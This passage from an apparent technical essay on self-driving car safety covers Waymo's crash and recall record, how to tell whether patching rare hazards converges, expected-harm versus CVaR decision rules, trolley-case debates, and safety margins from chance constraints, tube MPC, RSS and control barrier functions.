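These failures occurred in a fleet that, by Waymo's own figures, crashes much less often than human drivers. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. In December 2025, Waymo claimed "twelve times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes, also a reduction of about 92% (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

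The human figures are estimates, because many minor crashes never reach the police, but estimation errors are unlikely to explain differences this large. A low crash rate is also compatible with the recalls. Crash statistics mostly reflect common situations, such as junctions and turning traffic, which the software has handled many times. They do not include cases where a car passes a school bus or enters a construction zone without hitting anyone.

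They are also less informative about very rare hazards. If a hazard occurs once every 100 million miles, the upper end of Cruise's range, there is a 57% chance that it will not appear in 56.7 million miles. If a fleet drives m miles without encountering a particular kind of event, we can be 95% confident only that the event happens less often than about once every m/3 miles, which here is once every 19 million miles.

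### Whether patching each event converges

After each failure, a company finds the cause and updates its whole fleet. If there are only a limited number of ways to fail, this should eventually leave few surprises. The long-tail argument is that there may be so many, each so rare, that new ones keep occurring.

A simple model shows when each view is right. Suppose that events of kind i happen λ_i times per mile on average, and that developers fix each kind perfectly after its first appearance. After m miles, the rate of surprises that remains is

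U(m) = Σ λ_i exp(−λ_i m)

The exponential is the chance that the fleet has not yet met an event of kind i. The table compares two imaginary worlds that both start with 100 surprises per million miles.

| Miles driven | 100 kinds, each once per million miles | 100,000 kinds, each once per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 million | 0.005 | 99 |
| 1 billion | Almost 0 | 37 |

Ten million miles of patching solves the problem in the first world but achieves almost nothing in the second, and a developer could not tell the two worlds apart from the starting rate alone.

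Dividing the number of kinds of event that a fleet has met exactly once by the miles it has driven estimates the rate at which it will meet new kinds. This works because the expected number of kinds met once is Σ λ_i m exp(−λ_i m), which equals m × U(m). The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles and met 40 kinds of event exactly once, it should meet a new kind about every 2.5 million miles. If patching is converging, this interval should lengthen as the miles accumulate.

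Recall reports cannot provide the count because they include only events that a company or regulator treated as a safety defect. The count also depends on which events are grouped as one kind. The April closures in Phoenix involved signs at ramps, and the May closures involved cones between lanes. If these are the same kind, the June fix failed, but if they are different kinds, the fix may have worked for both and missed a third kind.

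Defenders of learning from accumulated miles reasonably argue that a car does not need to handle every possible event to be safer than a person. Suppose that human drivers have 10 injury crashes over some distance, and an automated fleet has 2 from familiar situations and 1 from surprises. The fleet is already much safer, although eliminating the surprises would still be worthwhile. An operator can also apply one car's experience to the whole fleet, as Waymo did when it restricted all its cars on the day of the San Antonio incident, whereas one human driver's discovery that a road floods does not reach other drivers.

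Shared software also has a drawback. Seven cars entered the same kind of closure in one day because they all had the same fault. Such clusters make a period without incidents hard to interpret. The autumn incidents in the November filing began on or after 1 October, more than three months after freeway service resumed, so several weeks without incidents would not have shown that the June fix was sufficient.

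The model also assumes that every fix fully works and adds no new faults, but Waymo's records contradict both assumptions. Closed-lane incidents continued after two software updates, and an update meant to change something else introduced the school-bus fault. If each release removes a fifth of the existing faults and adds two new ones, the number of faults settles at ten, where each release removes two and adds two.

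A company's mileage may also grow faster than its rate of surprises per mile falls. Waymo's flood recall in May covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, and its closed-lane recall in November covered 4,488 vehicles. If each vehicle drives as far as before, surprises per mile have to fall by about 16% to keep their total number constant. New cities and road types also bring events that the earlier miles did not contain. Low crash rates on city streets are therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars handle common dangers there, but they did not predict how the cars would behave at a freeway closure.

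## Choosing an action when the outcome is uncertain

A planner has to choose a trajectory without knowing what will happen along it. A parked van's door may open or stay shut, and a cyclist may ride straight on or cut in. Each trajectory therefore has several possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and the planner has to choose between these probability distributions. Two designers can agree on every probability and still disagree about which distribution is better.

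### Severity times probability

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a simple objective for this choice:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

Here X is a trajectory, x is one of its possible outcomes, s(x) is the severity of that outcome, and P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the trajectory. The sum is the expected harm of X, and the car takes the trajectory with the lowest expected harm.

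In Goodall's example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right. That avoids a crash if the bus returns to its own lane, which is unlikely, and otherwise causes a severe crash. With invented severities of 10 for a severe crash and 5 for a moderate one, squeezing past is better than hitting the bus only if the bus has more than a 50% chance of returning to its lane.

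Goodall considers the probabilities the most technically complex part of the formula and the severities the most morally difficult. If severity is measured by repair costs, the car will hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If it is measured by injury, the car will hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet makes a serious injury less likely. Many people would find this unfair to those who paid for protection.

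A system's decisions imply how severe each kind of error is, even if its designers never specified this. If a car brakes whenever the probability of a pedestrian ahead exceeds 2%, and this threshold minimises its expected loss, then missing a pedestrian must count as 49 times as bad as braking for nothing. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, shows how an outsider could estimate such a ratio from how often real hazards occur and how the car's rates of correct and needless braking change with the threshold. Bontempi also warns against moving a car to a new place without adjusting it. If a car trained in the Arizona desert drives the same way in central Naples, anyone who accepts its driving there implicitly accepts a lower weight on human life than its designers intended.

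### Three rules for one decision

In a simplified emergency, a car can either brake in a straight line, which always causes a harm of 3, or swerve, which causes no harm if it succeeds and a harm of 10 if it fails. If the swerve fails with probability p, its expected harm is 10p, which is below 3 when p is below 0.3. At p = 0.2, swerving has an expected harm of 2, so a planner that minimises expected harm swerves.

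A more cautious planner can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm in the worst share α of outcomes, where the designer chooses α. If α is 20% and p is 0.2, the worst 20% of outcomes from swerving are exactly the failed swerves, so the CVaR of swerving is 10. The CVaR of braking is 3, so this planner brakes.

Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a general formula in 2000:

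CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(h − c, 0)]/α }

The harm h varies from outcome to outcome, E is the average over all outcomes, and c is a cut-off above which an outcome counts as bad. An optimiser can search for the best trajectory and cut-off at the same time, which makes the measure practical for planning.

In the emergency example, the CVaR of swerving is 10p/α when p is at most α. Swerving therefore has the lower CVaR only when p is below 0.3α.

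| Rule | Share of outcomes it counts | Swerve if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 100% | 0.30 |
| CVaR | Worst 50% | 0.15 |
| CVaR | Worst 20% | 0.06 |
| CVaR | Worst 5% | 0.015 |
| Worst case | Only the worst possible outcome | Never, if failure is possible |

The main argument for minimising expected harm is that it gives the lowest total harm over many drives. In 1,000 such emergencies with p = 0.2, swerving causes a total harm of about 2,000 and braking causes 3,000. The main objection is that a low average can hide a few terrible outcomes. A designer can partly answer this by changing the severities. Rating a failed swerve at 20 instead of 10 lowers the threshold to 0.15, the same as counting only the worst half of outcomes.

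CVaR guards against rare, severe outcomes while still accounting for their probability. In the earlier cyclist example, a collision has a cost of 100 and slowing has a cost of 2. If the chance of a cut-in is 1%, the average cost of the worst 20% of outcomes when passing is 5, so a CVaR planner slows, while a planner that uses the overall average passes. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the average cost of the worst 20% falls to 0.5 and the CVaR planner passes too, but a worst-case planner still slows.

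This caution leads to more total harm, and no value of α is obviously right. CVaR is also harder to estimate because it depends on the rarest outcomes. If a planner simulates 50 possible futures, the worst 5% is only two or three of them.

CVaR can also lead to conflicting choices before and during an emergency. Suppose that one drive in ten leads to the choice between braking and swerving, with p = 0.2, and that the other nine cause no harm. Over all drives, a policy of swerving causes a harm of 10 in 2% of cases, so the average harm in the worst 20% is 1. A policy of braking causes a harm of 3 in 10% of cases, so the average harm in the worst 20% is 1.5. A designer who applies the rule to whole drives would program the car to swerve, but a planner that applies the same rule during the emergency would brake. Swerving has the lower expected harm in both calculations.

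The worst-case rule doesn't require probabilities, which is an advantage when no one trusts the available estimates. But almost any movement of a car could conceivably kill someone, so under this rule either all trajectories are equally bad or the car must stay parked. The rule is useful only if designers limit the events it covers.

### The dispute over trolley cases

In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, the driver of a runaway tram can let it kill five people or steer it onto a track where it will kill one. Writers on driverless cars have adapted the problem, for example by asking whether a car should hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

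The main objection to trolley cases is that they assume known outcomes. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) calls the trolley problem "fairly straight-forward" because it has a single decision with known consequences. An automated vehicle faces a series of decisions with unknown consequences and may misidentify what is around it. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) also lists risk and uncertainty among three differences between the trolley problem and programming cars for accidents. The other two are moral and legal responsibility and the situation in which people make the decision, since developers program a car in advance.

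*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* describes two further objections to trolley cases, which Johannes Himmelreich raised in 2018. The first is that trolley cases treat the design of autonomous vehicles as a purely moral problem, although people who disagree about morality still need a political agreement on how cars should drive. The second is that trolley cases leave out uncertainty. In one version, a bystander can stop the tram by pushing a heavy person in front of it, and philosophers assume that this would work.

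*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the use of trolley cases against four arguments: that they will not happen, that they differ morally from real collisions, that cars cannot deliberate in the way they require, and that they address the wrong question. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair also defend trolley cases in a 2025 book, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*. They compare a thought experiment to a laboratory because it removes real-world complications, which makes it easier to examine one moral issue.

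The emergency example partly supports each side. If the car knew whether the swerve would succeed, there would be little to debate, because a harm of 0 is better than 3 and 3 is better than 10. The difficulty is estimating the probability of failure and choosing between rules such as expected harm and CVaR, and a case with known outcomes cannot help with either.

Someone still has to choose the numbers 0, 3 and 10, which means comparing cases in which known people suffer known injuries. It may also matter who is harmed. Suppose braking injures the car's passenger and a failed swerve injures a cyclist in the next lane. The total expected harm is the same as before, and a trolley case is a natural way to ask whether the car may redirect danger towards the cyclist. Trolley cases can inform the severities and limits in an objective, but they cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

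Surveys of trolley cases are an unreliable source for those severities. Hölzer describes a study in which the share of people who preferred to save those of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% once they could choose equal treatment. Paulo and Kirchmair cite the same study as showing that 81.6% still preferred to save more lives when equal treatment was an option. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment.

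### Braking as the default

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that a car in such a dilemma should not swerve, because braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice given the car's limited information and the physics of braking and tyre grip. In the emergency example, this would mean that the swerve's chance of failure is never low enough to justify swerving.

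The limit on tyre grip gives some support to this view. On a dry road that allows a total acceleration of 7.8 m/s², a car using 6 m/s² to turn has only about 5 m/s² left for braking.

At high speed, however, a swerve can avoid an obstacle that the car could not stop for. Moving 2 m sideways at 6 m/s² takes 0.82 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 m/s covers about 24 m. Stopping from that speed takes 58 m, even with no delay. Braking needs less distance only below about 13 m/s (46 km/h). Goodall likewise notes that combining braking with swerving is often more effective at highway speeds. But after moving 2 m across, the car is still travelling sideways at almost 5 m/s. It has to straighten up without losing control, and the next lane has to be clear.

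Hölzer also argues for braking as the default, at least until cars can reliably estimate the extra risk of swerving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, already comes close to this default. As Hölzer summarises it, a car may evade a collision only if doing so is at least as safe for everyone as braking, does not cause another collision, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

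The phrase "at least as safe" is ambiguous. With a failure probability of 0.2, swerving is safer than braking if safety is measured by expected harm, but more dangerous if it is measured by the average harm in the worst 20% of outcomes. The ban on causing another collision does not resolve the ambiguity, because a car can only estimate the chance of causing one.

### Planners that distribute risk

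Even when total harm is low, it can be unfair if one group bears most of it. Goodall points out that society might reject automated cars that reduced deaths among people in vehicles but increased deaths among cyclists, even if fewer people died overall.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that considers how each trajectory divides risk. For each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm at each moment, and takes the highest result as that person's risk. It rejects trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk unless no others remain. It then adds the costs of delay and discomfort to a risk cost:

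J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk to all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power of at least 1.
- J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

The weights w set the importance of each principle. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final values to public agreement, but weighted all the principles equally in their tests.

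Giving equal weight to average risk and to the difference in risk between people can lead a planner to choose a plan that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose plan A gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05. The average is 0.03 and the difference is 0.04, for a total of 0.07. Plan B gives both people a risk of 0.05, so the average is 0.05, the difference is zero and the total is 0.05. If the plans are otherwise equal, the planner chooses B for its lower total, although the passenger's risk is five times as high. Philosophers call this problem levelling down. With this formula, designers can prevent it by giving the difference less than half the weight of the average.

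The greatest-harm term J_M brings back the worst-case rule, because it ignores probability. It adds the same amount for a swerve that fails one time in five as for one that fails one time in 5,000.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, offer an alternative that keeps the probabilities. Under one of their rules, when every action seems to lead to a collision, the car calculates the expected harm to each person and chooses the action that minimises the largest, as long as nobody else's exceeds a danger threshold. If braking harms the passenger by 3 and swerving has a 0.2 chance of harming a cyclist by 10, the largest expected harm is 3 for braking and 2 for swerving. The rule therefore favours swerving, but they also forbid the car to endanger people who had no part in creating the emergency, so it has to brake if the cyclist was merely riding in the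 next lane.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The other road users did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility term. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner posed similar risks to the car as the selfish planner did, but significantly lower risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

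In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to other road users was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, so the lower computed risk did not clearly reduce actual harm. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Their model includes uncertainty about where other road users will go but leaves out errors in sensing and vehicle control.

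### Later tests of risk distribution

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used three of the same principles (average risk, equality and greatest harm) to train a neural network. They trained it in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. One version was trained to keep a measure of everyone's risk below a limit, and another to limit only the car's own risk. The table gives the average computed risks under the strictest limit and those of a similar network trained without either measure.

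| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Limit on the car's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Limit on everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Limiting risk at all produced most of the benefit to others. Even a car that protects only itself has to avoid collisions, which also protects the people it might have hit. Considering everyone's risk reduced the average risk further, but this reduction was much smaller than the variation within the tests.

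The result also depended on how well the training worked. In a version of the network without memory of earlier moments, the limit on everyone's risk led to more risk for others (0.213) than the limit on the car's own risk did (0.158). Li and Okhrin calculated the risks to pedestrians and cyclists by adding noise to the true future paths of those road users, so real forecasts could give less reliable results.

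Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger and colleagues estimate every risk from the car's point of view. A driver who has not seen the automated car in their blind spot may be much less certain than the car about where it will go. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore also estimates the risk as each other road user would see it. Its collective cost is the average of the car's risk cost and that of the others.

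In 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a highway, the collective planner raised the car's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with a planner that considered only the car's perspective, and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that considered only the others' perspectives had the highest total risk cost, because it put its own car at considerable risk.

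In one merge, the collective planner entered a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict the car's path well, and otherwise waited for a larger one. This seems sensible, since a surprised driver may brake or swerve. But the simulated drivers never reacted to the car, and the researchers set the drivers' uncertainty by hand. The tests therefore show how the planner redistributes its own estimates of risk, but do not establish that it would prevent collisions with real drivers.

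### Judging a decision by its outcome

Suppose the car in the emergency example correctly estimates that swerving has a 0.2 probability of failure, and the swerve fails. The gap is +8, and braking would have caused a harm of only 3, but swerving was not necessarily the wrong decision.

In an example that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, a doctor is choosing among three drugs for a patient with a minor illness. The first will partly relieve the illness. Of the other two, one will cure the patient completely and one will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The first drug is clearly the right choice, although it is certain not to have the best outcome.

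A car can face the same kind of choice. Suppose one of the lanes beside it is clear and the other is occupied, but its planner cannot determine which. Swerving either way has an expected harm of 5, while braking has a harm of 3. In hindsight, swerving into the clear lane would always have been best, so anyone judging by outcomes would always call braking a mistake. That standard also cannot guide the planner, because the planner cannot identify the clear lane.

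A better standard is what was foreseeable, which must include more than what the software predicted. Cruise's software in San Francisco had no model of a person trapped under the car, so it may have estimated that pulling over was safe. But a competent developer could have foreseen that a pedestrian hit by the car might be trapped underneath it. NHTSA's question about whether Waymo's car was cautious enough near a school is also about what was foreseeable before the child appeared.

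According to Hölzer, Regulation 157 and Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving imply that a car may swerve only if the effect of swerving on harm is sufficiently foreseeable. The German law also requires the car to put human life first and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

Outcomes still matter as evidence of whether the estimates are accurate. If 9 of 20 such swerves fail, the predicted failure rate of 20% is probably wrong, because a true rate of 20% would produce at least that many failures only about 1% of the time. Outcomes can also determine who receives compensation, since an injured person may deserve it even if the car made the best available decision.

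### Estimates that are themselves unreliable

Goodall writes that a planner should account for the level of confidence in its estimates, but the formula for expected harm has no term for confidence. Suppose that, on the evidence, the failure probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The average is 0.25, so swerving has an expected harm of 2.5 and is still better than braking.

Every car in a fleet uses the same software, however, so the uncertainty does not average out. Over 1,000 emergencies, swerving would cause a total harm of about 1,000 if the true probability is 0.1 and about 4,000 if it is 0.4, compared with 3,000 for braking. A cautious designer could plan for the higher probability and have the car brake. This rule needs only a plausible range for the probability, but if the range is wide enough, it becomes the worst-case rule.

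Correcting the risk estimate before applying any rule also helps. A planner that compares many swerves tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that the chosen swerve will fail, but similar swerves failed 40% of the time in tests. If the estimate and the test record are equally reliable, a reasonable compromise is 30%, at which swerving has no advantage over braking.

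The harm from braking is also uncertain. On a slippery road it might be 6 instead of 3, which would raise the highest acceptable chance of a failed swerve from 0.3 to 0.6. But swerving also depends on grip, so its chance of failure would rise too. A planner that updates only one of these estimates may choose the wrong action.

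## Safety margins computed from bounds on error

A designer who does not trust a planner's probabilities can make the car act on the worst plausible one. Similarly, the designer can set a bound on the errors, calculate how much distance the car needs if they stay within it, and forbid every plan that leaves less. The planner then applies its objective only to the remaining plans. Engineers can calculate this distance in several ways, each with a guarantee that holds only if its assumptions are true.

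### Capping the probability of a collision

A chance constraint forbids any plan whose probability of collision exceeds a limit δ:

P(collision) ≤ δ

When only the sideways clearance matters, as beside a parked van, this limit becomes a fixed margin. Suppose the error in the estimated clearance is normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planned clearance must then be at least

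d = zσ

where z is the number of standard deviations that such an error exceeds with probability δ. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) gives a general version of this formula for a robot avoiding pedestrians. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a limit of one in a million requires about 0.95 m.

| Limit on the probability | z | Margin if σ = 0.2 m |
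|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.47 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.74 m |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 0.95 m |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.00 | 1.20 m |

Extra safety looks cheap here, since a limit 10,000 times as strict only doubles the margin.

If a forecast contains several paths, the limit applies to the average collision probability across them, weighted by how likely each path is. With a limit of 1%, a car cannot pass a cyclist who has a 10% chance of cutting in and being hit. If that chance is 0.5%, the car can pass, whether the collision would cause a scrape or a death, because the limit ignores severity. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) contrasts this kind of limit with a robust constraint, which must hold for every position that has any probability.

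The limit on crash risk usually applies to each moment of a plan rather than to a whole drive. If a car faced ten independent one-in-a-million risks of crashing every second, it would crash about once every 28 hours. The real rate should be much lower, because few moments come near the limit and successive errors are related, but it can't be calculated from the limit alone.

### Why one in a million is hard to trust

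A few hundred readings are enough to estimate a standard deviation, but they contain almost no information about errors 4.75 standard deviations from the mean. In satellite positioning, errors beyond two or three standard deviations are often more frequent than a normal distribution predicts, even when smaller errors fit it well (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*).

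Suppose, for example, that 99% of readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 m and the other 1%, perhaps taken beside tall buildings, have a standard deviation of 0.6 m. The overall standard deviation is 0.21 m, so a routine check would not reveal a problem. But the error exceeds 0.95 m in about 570 readings per million instead of one, and reducing that to one per million would require a margin of 2.2 m.

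Aviation engineers handle such tails with an overbound, a deliberately pessimistic distribution that gives large errors at least their real frequency. In the example, a normal distribution needs a standard deviation of 0.47 m to cover errors down to the one-in-a-million level, so it greatly exaggerates everyday errors. Li and colleagues fit the everyday errors and the tails with two different curves. For symmetrical errors, this reduced the average vertical protection level (the system's bound on its own height error) by 15% compared with a standard normal overbound. For lopsided errors, it reduced the level by 21% and 47% compared with two other methods.

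Making no assumption about the shape of the errors is impractical. For any error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives

P(error ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

A limit of one in a million then requires k to be about 1,000, which means a margin of 200 m beside the van. *U-OBCA* (2026) takes an intermediate approach and requires the limit to hold for every distribution sufficiently close to the estimated one.

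Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, note that planners often neglect uncertainty about another vehicle's heading, even though a car's corners sweep through extra space when it turns.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) argues that researchers should test whether planned collision probabilities match how often collisions occur. It proposes measures such as the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise. Several studies it cites report that robots collide much less often than the limit on collision probability allows, which suggests that the planners are too cautious.

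Overstating the uncertainty can be dangerous, just as understating it can. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be anywhere along a 10 m line across the road, and the car will occupy 2 m of it. The probability of contact is 20%. If worse sensors spread the possible positions over 100 m, the probability falls to 2%, and a plan that exceeded a 5% limit now meets it. Serfling and colleagues call this probability dilution.

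The paper's own planner combines uncertainty about the robot's position with uncertainty about the pedestrians. In closed-loop simulations of a small wheeled robot in a corridor 6 m wide, its success rate in crowded conditions was nearly 28% higher than those of established planners of the same type.

### A tube around the planned path

Tube-based predictive control accounts for errors that build up as the car moves. Engineers first set a bound on the disturbance in each time step, which might come from wind or an inaccurate tyre model. They then design a feedback controller that steers the car back towards its planned path, and calculate how far the car can still stray. This distance is the half-width of a band, or tube, around the path. They subtract it from the space available to the planner, a step known as constraint tightening. If the planned path satisfies the tightened limits, the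 car satisfies the original ones.

Suppose feedback reduces the tracking error e to a fraction ρ of its size in each step, and disturbances then add at most w:

e(t+1) ≤ ρe(t) + w

The error of a car that starts on its path never exceeds w/(1 − ρ). If feedback halves the error at each step (ρ = 0.5) and disturbances then add at most 0.1 m (w = 0.1 m), the error is at most 0.10 m after one step, 0.15 m after two and 0.175 m after three. It cannot exceed 0.2 m, because feedback would reduce an error of 0.2 m to 0.1 m, and disturbances could add back at most 0.1 m.

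A car 2.0 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m free on each side. Subtracting 0.2 m for tracking error and 0.3 m for localisation error leaves 0.25 m, so the planned path may move that far to either side of the lane centre. In a 3.0 m lane, the same bounds require the path to follow the lane centre exactly. If delay requires gentler steering feedback that removes only a fifth of the error per step, the tracking bound grows to 0.5 m and no path fits, even in the 3.5 m lane.

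The method also covers disturbances that always push the same way, because it does not assume that disturbances average out. *LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports that a race car stayed to the left of its reference line for an entire lap because of a steering offset, an uneven weight distribution or both. In the lane example, a constant push of 0.1 m per step would move the car 0.2 m off its path and keep it there, which is still inside the tube.

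A tube of constant width is easy to compute but wastes room, especially at the start of a plan, when errors have had little time to grow. Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026), in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, let the width s change during the plan:

ds/dt = −λs + f(x, u)

Here λ is the rate at which feedback shrinks errors, and f is the largest disturbance the model allows for the car's current state x and command u. The formula adds only one variable to the planner's calculation. In simulations on the Yas Marina circuit, the tube grew most where a controller without a tube would have broken its limits.

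However, they kept their bound on tyre error narrow to prevent excessive caution. It covers a change of up to 2.5% in peak sideways force in either direction. For an assumed friction coefficient of 0.8, the tube covers values from 0.78 to 0.82, but a slippery road might have a coefficient of 0.4.

### A safe following distance

A following distance has to allow for what the driver ahead might do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) addressed this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules they developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems. They wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage, because they estimated that showing a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and developers would have to start again after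 every change to the planning software.

RSS assumes the worst behaviour within stated limits. The car ahead brakes as hard as B. The car behind takes a response time T to react, may accelerate by up to a during that time, and then brakes by at least b. If the rear and front cars travel at v_r and v_f, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r T + ½aT² + (v_r + aT)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The table gives the calculation for two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s².

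| Part of the distance | T = 0.5 s | T = 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled at the initial speed before braking | 10.0 m | 20.0 m |
| Added by accelerating | 0.25 m | 1.0 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 55.1 m | 60.5 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Safe distance | 40.4 m | 56.5 m |

The extra half-second adds 16 m. A car at 20 m/s covers 10 m in that time, and the other 6 m comes from the higher speed that the rear car may reach before it brakes. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that rely on computing outside the vehicle. In the example above, each extra tenth of a second of communication delay would add about 3 m.

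The proof that the rear car never hits the front one uses induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate by at most a for the response time, then must brake by at least b until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The safe distance is exactly long enough for this, so the cars don't collide before then, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer proof checker to verify the rule for driving in a straight line.

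The theorem covers only cars that respect the assumed limits. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises from 40.4 to 45.4 m, and a rear car that keeps only 40.4 m may hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know how hard the one ahead can brake. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would solve this but require 65.4 m. They want regulators to choose the assumed limits, because the choice determines what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

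The formula also treats measured speeds as exact. If the front car is measured at 20 m/s but is travelling at 19 m/s, the safe distance is 42.8 m, so a designer has to add an allowance for sensor error.

The RSS rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They do not guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot prevent every other driver from hitting it. The rules also cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility, such as the gap between queuing vehicles from which the child in Santa Monica emerged.

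### Correcting unsafe commands

A control barrier function works on commands instead of whole plans. The designer chooses a function h of the car's state x that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A software filter then enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but the permitted rate falls as h approaches zero, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there. If the planner or driver requests a command u₀, the filter sends the permitted command u that makes ‖u − u₀‖² as small as possible. A safe request therefore passes through unchanged.

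Suppose a car must stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front. With a distance D and a speed v, the function is h = D − 1.5v. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 36 m behind a vehicle at a steady 18 m/s, so h is 6 m. If α is 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

18 − 20 − 1.5u ≥ −0.5 × 6

where u is the car's acceleration. The highest permitted value is 0.67 m/s², so the filter would cut a request for 1.5 m/s² to 0.67. At a distance of 31 m, h is only 1 m, and the filter would make the car brake at 1 m/s² or more.

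This calculation again assumes perfect measurements. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced the stricter condition that a command be safe for every true state that could have produced the estimate. If the estimated distance of 36 m could be 1 m too long and the front vehicle's estimated speed 0.5 m/s too high, the highest permitted acceleration falls from 0.67 to 0. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested this approach on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

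The filter can allow for delay by using a predicted state, as the steering controllers described earlier do. With a delay of 0.4 s and steady speeds, the gap narrows by 0.8 m during the delay, and the limit becomes 0.4 m/s². *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) presents a simulation of an adaptive cruise control system of this kind. With an accurate prediction, the car kept its distance as well as a car without delay. The paper also offers a simulation with the delay underestimated by half as evidence that the method tolerates such errors.

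The filter can fail if the vehicle cannot brake as hard as the filter requires. If the vehicle 31 m ahead were travelling at 8 m/s, the condition would require braking at 7.7 m/s², but a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 allows only 3.9 m/s². *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore includes actuator limits, as well as state-estimation errors, in the guarantee.

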